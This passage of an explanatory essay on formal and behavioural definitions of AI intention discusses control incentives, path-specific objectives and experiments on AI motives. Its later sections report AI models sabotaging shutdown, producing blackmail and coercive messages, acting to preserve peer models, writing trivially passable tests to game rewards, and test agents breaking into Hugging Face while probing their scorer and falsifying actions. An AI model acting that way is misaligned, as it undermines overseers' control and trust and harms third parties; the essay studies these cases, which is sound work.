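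Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, turn this idea into a general theory. Their example is a system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage. Auditors suspect that it treats red cars more harshly, but a car's colour may also affect its speed, for instance because other drivers react to it. The auditors therefore let a blue car drive past and recolour it in the video, so that the system receives footage of a red car moving at the speed it had as a blue one. This works even if some unrecorded feature of the road influences both the speed and the decision, which would make the mediation formula fail. The causal structure is the same as in the submarine example, with the colour as the action, the speed as O and the ticket as the result.

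They call a counterfactual distribution *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions can draw samples from it. Their main constraint is that each unit, such as a car, a patient or a voyage, can go through each mechanism only once. The auditors' experiment is possible because feeding different versions of the action to different mechanisms respects this constraint. The spy's bribe is harder because keeping the raiders' destination while removing the bribe's effect on the convoy would require the convoy to choose its harbour twice in the same setting, once with the bribe and once without.

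Experimenting on the other variables does not remove this limit. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that if no experiment of this kind can realize a counterfactual, nobody can calculate it from the results of such experiments without assumptions beyond the causal graph. Versions A and B of the bribe give the same results in every such experiment, because the convoy sails only once in each.

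Splitting the bribe gives a different quantity from the one in the definition. Suppose the harbour master responds to the money and the convoy's planners respond to rumours of it. An experimenter who pays in secret gets an honest harbour master and an undisturbed convoy, and the raiders find the convoy every time. They go where the convoy is without the bribe, whereas under the definition they would go where it would have been with the bribe. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies effects of this form, in which the witness has the same value on every route. If intention were defined this way, the spy would count as intending to affect only the raiders' destination, in both version A and version B.

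Software can avoid the constraint. *Counterfactual World Models* notes that a known simulator can directly supply the correspondence between outcomes under different actions. If an artificial agent acts in a simulation, an investigator can store the random numbers, run the same episode under each action, and copy an outcome from one run into the other. This requires access to everything random in the episode. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) points out that two models of a simulated robot may produce the same visible movements from different hidden friction or contact, and so differ on what counts as the same episode. An investigator also cannot replay a human user who takes part.

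### Replacing the counterfactual with a random draw

Another way out is to change the definition. *Random fixing* draws O's value from the distribution that the chosen action usually produces, without regard to the setting, instead of using the value that the action would have produced in the same setting. VanderWeele and colleagues proposed effects of this kind in 2014 for cases with a recanting witness. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) had described the natural direct effect similarly, with the intermediate variable still arising at random from its distribution under the original action.

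Random fixing needs only two experiments, one to find the distribution and one to impose draws from it. For a single outcome, it gives the right-hand side of the mediation formula, whether or not the formula's assumptions hold. It therefore gives the same verdict as the original definition on the garage's booking system, where fixing attendance at a random draw makes not calling worth 9.

In the submarine example, a random heading matches the position of the mines half the time, so D=0 is worth 1/2 in both models. D=1 is worth 1, so random fixing implies that the spy did not intend to affect the heading. This is right for Model 2 but wrong for Model 1, where the spy steers the submarine into the mines and can get a hit only through the heading. Random fixing removes the match between heading and mines that the spy steered to create.

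If only the raiders' destination is drawn from its distribution under the bribe, it matches the convoy's unbribed harbour with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is less than 0.7. Drawing only the convoy's harbour is worth 0, because the harbour master then sends the raiders to the other one. Drawing both from a single trial is worth 1, because under the bribe the raiders and the convoy always go to the same harbour. The minimal set therefore contains both variables, so the spy intends to affect both in each version. In version A, one of these is a harbour that the bribe changes in only one setting out of five.

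How the experimenter draws the values also matters. If the destination and the convoy's harbour were drawn separately, they would match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. This is still less than 0.7, so even the two together would no longer account for the bribe.

| | Same value as in that setting | Random draw | Split action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, Model 1 | Heading and hit | Hit only | Heading and hit |
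| Submarine, Model 2 | Hit only | Hit only | Hit only |
| Bribe, version A | Destination only | Destination and convoy's harbour | Destination only |
| Bribe, version B | Destination and convoy's harbour | Destination and convoy's harbour | Destination only |

Experiments can check the verdicts from both random draws and split actions, but the two methods disagree about version A, and only the split action distinguishes the submarine models. The bribe shows that choosing between the methods means deciding what it is to keep the raiders' destination. A random draw keeps how often they visit each harbour, while the split action keeps how they decide where to go.

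One defense of random fixing is that nobody should attribute to an agent an intention that no experiment could confirm. Robins and colleagues similarly want every causal effect to correspond to something an experimenter could do. But the spy in Model 1 believes that it is steering, and may be able to say so. A definition that ignores this belief avoids depending on missing evidence about the world, but it also discards available evidence about the agent.

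*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* lets the distribution for the random draw depend on background variables that the observer has measured. If the observer knows where the mines lie and draws the heading from its distribution given their position, D=0 is worth 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2, and random fixing gives the original verdicts. The verdict about the spy therefore depends on what the observer has measured, although nothing about the spy has changed. If the distribution depends on every background factor, O has only one possible value for each setting, and the random draw is the counterfactual value again.

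## Instrumental goals and what the causal graph shows

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. It has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before it finishes. Nobody gave the robot the goal of staying on, but it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. By Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, the robot intentionally causes each of these steps, because it would skip any step that was going to happen anyway. Everitt and colleagues had already formalised instrumental goals in 2021, using a different nested counterfactual.

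### The control incentive

An older idea, the *value of control*, asks whether an agent would do better if it could set some variable directly. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that this covers things the agent has no way to bring about. A chess program would always do better if it could make its opponent resign at once, but that doesn't help to predict its moves. They therefore count only what the agent can influence through its own decision. Everitt and colleagues call the resulting notion an *instrumental control incentive*. There is one on a variable X if, for every optimal policy π, there is some situation the agent might observe and some alternative decision *d* for which

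E[U(π, **X as under *d***)] ≠ E[U(π)].

Both averages are over the settings that fit what the agent has observed. The part in bold is the nested counterfactual, in which the agent carries on with π and only X responds as if the decision had been *d*. Suppose the coffee robot carries out its whole plan, but its power supply behaves as if the robot had not resisted being switched off. The robot then fetches no coffee, so it has a control incentive on staying on.

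Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition for intending to affect an outcome X changes the action and keeps the outcome, whereas Everitt and colleagues' control incentive does the reverse. In mediation analysis, the quantity Everitt and colleagues use is called a *natural indirect effect*, the part of an action's effect that passes through X.

### Control incentives in the matched pairs

In both matched pairs, the agent observes nothing before it acts and D=1 is the only optimal action, so each variable requires only one comparison. The table shows this comparison for O, the submarine's heading in the first pair and the raiders' destination in the second.

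| | Value of D=1 | Value of D=1, with O as under D=0 | Control incentive on O | Intends to affect O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, Model 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Submarine, Model 2 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Bribe, version A | 0.7 | −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Bribe, version B | 0.7 | 0.7 | No | Yes |

In Model 1, D=0 would have steered the submarine away from the mines, so giving it the D=0 heading means it certainly misses them instead of certainly hitting them. In Model 2, the heading is the same under either action. In version A of the bribe, the raiders would go where the unbribed harbour master would have sent them. The convoy would be there in only one setting out of five, so the spy would get 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. In version B, the convoy would be there every time.

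Experiments cannot establish whether there is a control incentive on O in either pair. Their results are consistent with any value from 0 to 1 in the first pair and from −0.1 to 0.7 in the second. The incentive is absent only if the true value is the maximum of its range.

Version B also shows that an agent can intend to affect an outcome without having a control incentive on it. The raiders go to the same harbour whether or not the spy pays, so there is no control incentive on their destination. There is no control incentive on the convoy's harbour either, because a bribed harbour master reports the convoy's location wherever it is. But if both variables behaved as they would without the bribe, the raiders would always miss the convoy and the spy would get −0.3. The control incentive exists only for the two variables together, so checking them one at a time would not reveal it.

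The two notions can also differ in the other direction, with a control incentive on an outcome the agent does not intend. Suppose that Louis, who plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, is fond of Sibella, and her death subtracts 20 from the 100 he gains. The bomb is then worth 80 to him, and it would be worth 100 if Sibella fared as she would have without it, so there is a control incentive on her death. But he does not intend her death, because if it were certain, not planting the bomb would be worth −20, which is still less than the 80 from planting it. Ward and colleagues describe the control incentive in terms of whether optimal policies would "benefit (or suffer)" from control over a variable, and Louis suffers from his control over Sibella's death.

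Intention also requires more than a control incentive does, because the outcome must account for the agent's choice and not just make some difference. The spy, which loses 0.2 by choosing D=1, has a control incentive on the heading whenever it gives Model 1 a probability above zero, but it intends to affect the heading only if that probability is at least 0.8.

The value of control needs no nested counterfactual, but it can miss an instrumental goal. In Model 1 the spy already gets a hit every time, so controlling the heading directly would add nothing, even though steering is the only way the spy gets its hits.

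### The graphical criterion

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. A graph *admits* a control incentive on X if at least one model with that graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision admits a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the decision through X to a utility variable.

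Ward and colleagues prove that the same criterion applies to intentionally causing an outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. The graph has arrows from the fire to the payout and from the payout to Bob's utility, but none from the car to his utility, so he did not intend to destroy the car. If Bob disliked Alice, the graph would have that arrow, and the criterion would no longer settle whether he intended to destroy it.

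The first half of their proof, *soundness*, shows that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that lacks such a path. Suppose no path leads from the decision to O. Then O has the same value under the agent's policy and under the alternative, so guaranteeing O changes nothing. The remaining variables therefore satisfy the inequality without O, which contradicts minimality. If no path leads from O to utility, guaranteeing O cannot affect how well the alternative does, and the same contradiction follows.

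This argument avoids the gap in Ward and colleagues' proof about actual causation, where holding a second variable fixed could change O. If no path leads from the decision to O, none leads to any variable that influences O, so holding those variables fixed does not change O. The argument also works separately in each setting of the background factors, so this part of the theorem does not need their assumption that those factors are independent.

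The second half, *completeness*, is that every graph with such a path has some model in which the agent intentionally causes the outcome. Ward and colleagues construct one in which each variable on the path, ending with utility, takes its highest or lowest value when the previous variable does. The agent's policy starts the path at the highest value, and every alternative policy starts it at the lowest. If O were guaranteed to take its highest value, an alternative would do just as well, so the agent intentionally causes that value in every setting.

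If we know the graph and the path is missing, we can rule out the intention without knowing the equations, the probabilities or the reference set, but if the path is present, we learn only that the intention is possible. In version A of the bribe, for example, a path leads from the bribe through the convoy's harbour to the spy's utility, yet by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the spy does not intend to affect that harbour.

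### Whether experiments reveal the graph

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships. They give two diagrams that predict the same results for every policy, but only one has an arrow from X to utility, so only that one has a control incentive on X. An experimenter could tell the two apart by setting X directly. The submarine models are harder to tell apart because they also predict the same results for every experiment that sets O.

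Model 1 has an arrow from D to O but none from D to R, so the spy's action affects the result only through the heading. Model 2 has an arrow from D to R but none from D to O. Experiments prove that at least one of these arrows exists, because D completely determines whether there is a hit, but they do not show which. When D is changed, the submarine still goes to each side half the time, which is what we would expect if D had no effect on O. When D is changed and O is held fixed, the submarine hits a mine just as often, which is what we would expect if D had no direct effect on R.

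A missing arrow from D to O can mean that D does not change O's distribution, or that O would be the same in each setting whatever the agent did. The soundness proofs need the second, stronger claim. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, classes causal influence diagrams as interventional models and reserves the counterfactual level for models with structural equations. An experiment can prove that D affects O by finding a change in O's distribution, but finding no change does not prove that the arrow is missing. This is a problem for investigators because the criterion gives a definite answer only when a path is missing.

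An undetected arrow from D to O matters less when the conditions for the mediation formula hold. If O has the same distribution under both actions, the formula gives the same expected utility whichever action sets O's value, so there is no control incentive on O even if D changes it in individual settings. In the submarine example, the hidden coin violates those conditions.

The bribe has no hidden common cause, and experiments reveal its graph. Paying changes how often the convoy uses each harbour, and if the experimenter also sets the convoy's harbour, paying changes where the raiders go. Both versions have the same arrows, but they differ in whether there is a control incentive on the raiders' destination and whether the spy intends to affect the convoy's harbour. Even a complete and correct graph therefore cannot settle either question.

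### Removing an incentive by cutting paths

A designer has an advantage over an investigator because the designer chooses some of the arrows. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, not for real clicks. There is then no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward. The model must predict what the user would click with their original opinions, since otherwise the effect of earlier posts on those opinions would affect the reward again.

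Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this approach. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. They train the agent to maximise the effect of its action on reward that does not pass through the delicate part, Z. The agent's score for an action *a* is then, apart from a constant,

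U(*a*, **Z as under a default action**).

This is another nested counterfactual, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify it beyond a single time-step. An early change in the rest of the environment is a recanting witness because it can affect later rewards both directly and through Z. Even within a single time-step, a hidden common cause can prevent identification, as the submarine example shows.

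However, a designer can remove the incentive without getting the counterfactual right. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to choose the value of Z: simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, use a rule for how Z normally changes, or freeze Z at its current value. None of these values responds to the agent's action, so all three methods remove the path from the action to Z.

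Suppose a designer wants the submarine spy to have no incentive to steer, and takes D=0 as the default. If the heading is set to what it would be under D=0, both actions are worth 0 in Model 1, while in Model 2 D=1 is worth 1 and D=0 is worth 0. A designer who doesn't know which model is true could instead draw the heading at random. Both actions are then worth 1/2 in both models, so the spy has no incentive to steer in either. But in Model 2, the spy also loses a reason to choose D=1 that had nothing to do with steering.

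The greater risk comes when a designer uses experiments to decide whether a cut is necessary. An experimenter who sees that the submarine's heading has the same distribution under both actions might conclude that the spy cannot influence it and leave the reward alone. In Model 1 the spy would then go on steering submarines into the mines. Version B of the bribe shows that it is also unsafe to calculate the control incentive on each variable and stop if there is none. The spy has no control incentive on the convoy's harbour or the raiders' destination, but intends to affect both. Cutting the path is a stronger guarantee because it rules out the intention as well as the incentive.

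An agent can still affect something after its incentive to do so is removed. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained as if the person always stayed put takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person falls in by accident. In a second experiment, a simulated recommendation system, all three ways of choosing Z slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Users in the simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that an agent with no motive to change it is unlikely to do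 harm by accident. They say this is hard to prove.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the graphical criterion to training language models on tasks with several steps. Its method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, and the new method did not. The paper's theorem states that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on later states or rewards, because the graph has no path from its action through them to the reward it is trained on. The theorem also states that the agent has a control incentive on the overseer's approval, although the graph by itself shows only that this is possible. If the overseer's approval depends on what actually happened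 afterwards, the graph again has a path through later states, and in the paper's experiments the model could then learn to cheat again.

They also warn that the method does not guarantee good behaviour, because a model may have acquired goals that this stage of training did not reward. The path is missing from the training objective, but Ward and colleagues' theorem rules out an intention only if the path is also missing from the model that represents the agent's own beliefs and goals.

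## Testing intention through behaviour

Investigators can seldom read an AI system's beliefs and goals directly, but they can change its circumstances and watch how it responds. Ward and colleagues test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, the agent had been acting at least partly to bring that outcome about. Ward and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this *behavioural intention* coincides with their definition of intention in terms of the agent's beliefs. The proof requires the experimenter to guarantee the outcome in a particular way, and experiments on real AI systems usually do it differently.

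### The definition and the proof

A *policy oracle* maps each changed environment to the policy that the agent would adopt there. Suppose the agent adopts the policy π in the unchanged environment. It behaviourally intends to cause an outcome in a setting if there is a set of variables, including the outcome's variable, and a set of settings, including this one, such that the agent would adopt a different policy if those variables kept the values π would have given them in those settings. As in the definition based on beliefs, no smaller set of variables or settings may have the same effect.

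This definition does not mention utility, so an investigator can apply it without knowing what the agent wants. It also applies to any system that adapts to a guarantee, even one that does not reason about consequences. Ward and colleagues accept this breadth, and think that ascribing intent becomes more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a utility maximiser.

The equivalence theorem assumes that the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning its policy has the highest expected utility in every changed environment. It also assumes that the agent chooses π over an alternative policy only if π is strictly better, so the agent chooses the alternative when the two tie.

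Let U(π) be the expected utility of π in the unchanged environment, and V(π) its expected utility when the chosen variables are fixed at the values π would give them. The proof depends on the equation V(π) = U(π), which holds because an agent that follows π gets the same values for those variables whether or not they are fixed.

- Suppose the agent switches to another policy, π̂, when the variables are fixed. Because it is robustly optimal, V(π̂) is at least V(π), which equals U(π). The alternative with the outcomes guaranteed is therefore at least as good as the original policy, which is the condition for intention in the definition based on beliefs.
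- Suppose instead that this condition holds, so V(π̂) is at least U(π), which equals V(π). If V(π̂) is larger, π is no longer optimal and the agent must switch. If the two are equal, the rule about ties makes it switch.

The argument works for any set of variables and settings, so the two definitions also agree about which sets are minimal. But they agree only if the agent's reference set contains every policy the agent might switch to. The behavioural definition has no reference set, because the agent chooses its own alternative. Daniel, the philanthropist, would switch programmes if someone guaranteed the schools, but not if someone guaranteed only the clinics. The behavioural test therefore implies that he intended to support schools but not clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoided this odd verdict by comparing his choice only with doing nothing. An experimenter could avoid it only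 by removing the other programme from Daniel's options.

The rule about ties also needs a designated alternative. The video app does equally well whether it matches the user's mood or always shows addictive material, so if the rule applied to every pair of policies, the app could follow neither policy.

### Constant and counterfactual fixing

In *counterfactual fixing*, each outcome keeps the value that π would have given it in that setting, so V(π) = U(π). Experimenters usually use the simpler *constant fixing*, in which they fix the outcome at one stated value and tell the agent they have done so.

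For example, suppose one spy believes Model 1, in which the action steers the submarine, and another believes Model 2, in which the action determines whether the mines stay where they are. To avoid ties, suppose also that choosing D=1 lowers each spy's utility by 0.1.

| Expected utility | Model 1, D=1 | Model 1, D=0 | Model 2, D=1 | Model 2, D=0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
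| Heading fixed at side 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Heading fixed as under D=1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Both spies choose D=1 when nothing is fixed. If the experimenter announces that the submarine will go to side 0, both switch to D=0, and the test implies that both had intended the heading. This is wrong for the spy who believes Model 2, where the action never affects the heading. That spy leaves the mines in place because the submarine is about to sail into them. Once the submarine is bound for side 0 wherever the mines are, leaving them in place works only half the time, which is no better than moving them, and carries a penalty of 0.1. The guarantee therefore removes the spy's reason to leave them there, so it switches.

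With counterfactual fixing, D=1 is still worth 0.9 in both models, and only the spy who steers has a reason to switch. The redefinition discussed earlier, which draws the heading at random, gives the same figures as using the constant.

Constant fixing can also miss an intention. In a constructed variation on Model 1, D=1 also summons a patrol boat, which sinks half of any submarines that miss the mines, and the spy gets 1 for any sinking. Ordinarily the patrol boat sinks nothing, because D=1 steers every submarine into a mine. If the heading is fixed at side 0, D=1 is worth 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.65 and D=0 is worth 0.5, so the spy still chooses D=1 and seems not to care about the heading. With counterfactual fixing, D=0 is worth 1 and D=1 is worth 0.9, so the spy switches to D=0.

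The two methods agree if the outcome has only one possible value under the agent's policy. They also agree if the action, apart from its effect on the outcome, adds the same amount to utility in every setting, as in the garage's booking system, where each call lowers utility by 3. But even there, the constant does not show which result the system intended, because the system would stop calling whether the customer was certain to come or certain not to.

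To carry out counterfactual fixing, an experimenter needs one of the means described earlier: the equations and a view of the mines, a simulator that can replay the voyage with a recorded heading, or a way to split the spy's signal.

The agent must also learn of the guarantee before it chooses, and should learn nothing else. Announcing the recorded heading would also reveal where the mines are, which in other games could change the agent's choice for an unrelated reason. It is better to announce only the rule, that the submarine will go wherever it would have gone under D=1. An agent that understands and believes this announcement will respond to it even if the experimenter cannot keep the promise. A one-off test is therefore possible with agents that understand language, though it depends on their trust.

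### CoinRun and GPT-4

In 2024, Ward and colleagues applied their definition to two kinds of system, one of which was an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin. In the standard levels the coin is always at the right end. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that an agent trained on these levels runs to the end even if the coin is somewhere else. Even with the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change course for a coin put in front of it, so by their definition it had intended to get the coin.

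This is constant fixing, but the difference matters little here, because an agent that completes a standard level always gets the coin. A nearby coin isn't quite guaranteed, however, since the agent still has to take it. Ward and colleagues also concede that nobody could check every set of outcomes that includes the coin. Their result shows that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour, but it may have been one reason among several. They report no rates for either agent.

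The other system was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Here the experimenters made the guarantee by adding a sentence to the prompt, and counted a reply as different if its meaning had changed. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek medical help.

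In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the question already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed that this was a good choice. If the question mentioned an apple, it went on hinting. The apple is a useful control because it shows that naming a fruit was not enough to change the reply. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and then towards "banana", as one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

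The last test went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make the explosive.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. In the first, GPT-4 did not recognise what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, much as Louis did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Teaching the user was then unintentional, and the definition gave the wrong result because the experimenters had misidentified GPT-4's beliefs. In the second, GPT-4 understood the text all along, but the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say,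 teaching the user may have been intentional.

On either reading, the added sentence made translating less attractive. That breaks the equation V(π) = U(π), just as constant fixing does for the spy who believes Model 2. A control prompt could detect this by naming the explosive without claiming that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not be what caused the refusal.

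### Cues, beliefs and noise

A changed reply is also hard to interpret because the same behaviour can come from an intention to mislead or from a learned habit. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith et al. suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

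The conclusion depends on which outcome the experimenter fixes. Opening the door guarantees access to the garden, and either kind of dog would then stop whining, so this shows only that the dog wanted to go out. Fixing the owner's belief tests whether the dog whined to change that belief. Smith and colleagues recommend similar comparisons for language models, but warn that a prompt can change a model's beliefs as well as its incentives. They think it is difficult at best to say what current models believe and want, and that there may be no determinate answer.

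Language models also change their behaviour for no good reason. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model at 240 points in its reasoning about a grid task, added one sentence and made the model choose an action. A neutral sentence that mentioned no action changed the model's preferred action in 9.6% of cases. The rate will differ for other tasks, but the behavioural definition counts any change of policy, so an experimenter needs a neutral sentence for comparison. If a guarantee changed the action about as often as a neutral sentence did, the change would not be evidence of intention.

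### Why models resist being shut down

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some AI models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in the middle of a task. They might do this to keep running, or only to finish the task. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested these explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to request maths problems one at a time, and partway through it received a message that its next request would shut down the machine. The researchers counted it as compliant only if it made that request immediately, and ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

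| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No instruction about precedence, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

They also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with both versions of the clearer instruction and with the version that had the later shutdown, and the models complied in all 500 runs of each. They concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, though they did not rule out some preference for self-preservation.

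Only the last version in the table fixes an outcome, by holding the task's completion constant at "finished". The model then has no reason left to resist, which by the behavioural definition is good evidence that finishing the task was a reason for resisting. The versions with clearer instructions change what the model has been asked to do, so full compliance shows that the instruction outweighed whatever motives the model had.

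However, a model that resists shutdown to finish its task also intends to stay on, as the coffee-fetching robot does, because it would have no reason to interfere if nothing could switch it off. The last version in the table cannot show whether the model wants to stay on for its own sake as well.

For example, suppose a model assigns a value of 2 to finishing its task, 2 to staying on for its own sake and 3 to obeying an instruction to accept shutdown. Before it finishes, resisting shutdown is worth 4 and complying is worth 3, so it resists, though it would not do so for the sake of the task alone. After it finishes, resisting is worth 4 and complying is worth 5, so it complies. A model that assigns 4 to finishing, 0 to staying on and the same 3 to obeying would behave identically in both situations. Removing the instruction would distinguish them, because after finishing, the first model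 would still have a reason to resist and the second would not.

The version in which a newer model replaces Gemini tests self-preservation more directly, because the model has more to lose. It still complied every time, so any wish to survive was weaker than its tendency to follow a clear instruction. But the model may not have believed the threat. According to a language model that classified its reasoning, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of a puzzle in 33% of the runs in which it did not comply, and in 89% of the non-compliant runs with an advance instruction.

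The effect of clearer instructions also varies with their wording and placement. In Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, increasingly clear instructions, the strongest of which gave shutdown priority over everything else, reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. The Google DeepMind researchers found that Palisade's wording worked less well than their own in their set-up. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. One set of prompts therefore can't establish a model's motive.

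### Threats and peers

Other experiments test whether a behaviour goes away when a possible motive is removed. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues put language models in scenarios where the model was threatened or its goal conflicted with what its operators wanted, and in versions without these features. Both this study and *Propensity Inference* (2026), which made the same comparison in similar environments, found more unsanctioned behaviour when there was a conflict or a threat.

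Removing a threat is a form of constant fixing, because the model will go on running whatever it does. If the model then misbehaves less, that is some evidence that it had been trying to avert the threat. But removing the threat also removes the description of the model's possible replacement, and that description might by itself suggest a story in which an AI fights back. A better comparison prompt would describe the threat and then say that somebody had already dealt with it.

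An experiment can also remove the supposed reason for a behaviour and find that the behaviour persists. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a follow-up to a 2025 stress test of 16 models, in which blackmail rates reached 96%. In the follow-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 produced coercive messages even when the scenario contained neither a goal conflict nor an imminent threat to their autonomy, so at least some of their coercion had another cause. The paper argues that goal preservation alone cannot explain it. The threat might still have made coercion more frequent, since a reason can contribute to behaviour without being necessary for it.

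A change in what the model knows is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports on experiments at the University of California in which models acted to preserve other AI models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A model must know about another model to want to protect it, but that knowledge could also prompt the behaviour in other ways. Telling a model that its peer will survive whatever the model does would test the motive more directly. If the model then stopped interfering, the peer's survival would have been a reason for its behaviour.

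### The motives of the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a computer-security benchmark broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

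The investigators examined the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the program that scored their work, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping other agents. An agent could have several motives, but for around 60% the main one was learning about the scorer, and for around 30% it was finding solutions or records.

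This evidence came from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and from the messages the agents had sent each other, without any fixing. The three investigators could not read it all, so they delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. They did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and they warn that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified, although the investigators found only small tests of the technique.

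Even an accurate count of stated motives would not show which ones mattered. At least 86 of the 100 agents expressed interest in both the scorer and the solutions or records (97 + 89 − 100 = 86). An agent with both motives might have joined for either one alone, like Louis when he wants both people at the table dead. If so, it would still have joined for the solutions or records after being given the scorer's code. To show that the two motives together accounted for its choice, an experimenter would have to give it both the code and the solutions or records.

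The transcripts contain something close to an experiment. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the programs its task depended on. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. If an agent changes its behaviour after its expected gain changes, that is better evidence of its motive than the reason it states. But this was a single case, and nobody controlled what else changed.

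The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents had already worked out how to produce answers that would pass, so they could have submitted them at once and got full marks. An investigator who reasoned from the true situation would conclude that learning about the scorer was worth nothing to the agents, and would miss their main motive. Applying the behavioural definition therefore requires a model of the situation as the agents saw it, which is harder to get from behaviour.

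The obvious experiment would be to rerun the agents with access to the scorer's code and count how many still joined. But the investigators could not query the model that about 95% of the agents ran on, and OpenAI said its researchers couldn't either. The agreed scope also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. The Decoder lists that question among those METR wanted independent investigations of such incidents to answer.

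Asking the model afterwards would be a poor substitute. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident. When the researchers also inserted the corresponding concept into the model's internal activity from before the reply, the model claimed that the word had been intentional, sometimes with a plausible explanation. The answer evidently depends on the model's earlier internal state, so it carries some information, but a model can sincerely report an intention that somebody else has planted.

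## What behaviour reveals about the agent's own causal model

In both matched pairs, experiments on the world leave open what the agent intended. A defender of the definitions can reply that this doesn't matter, because intention depends on the agent's own causal model. If the spy believes that its signal steers the submarine, it intended the heading, whatever the truth about submarines and mines. The reply needs three claims to be true:

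- the agent has a causal model;
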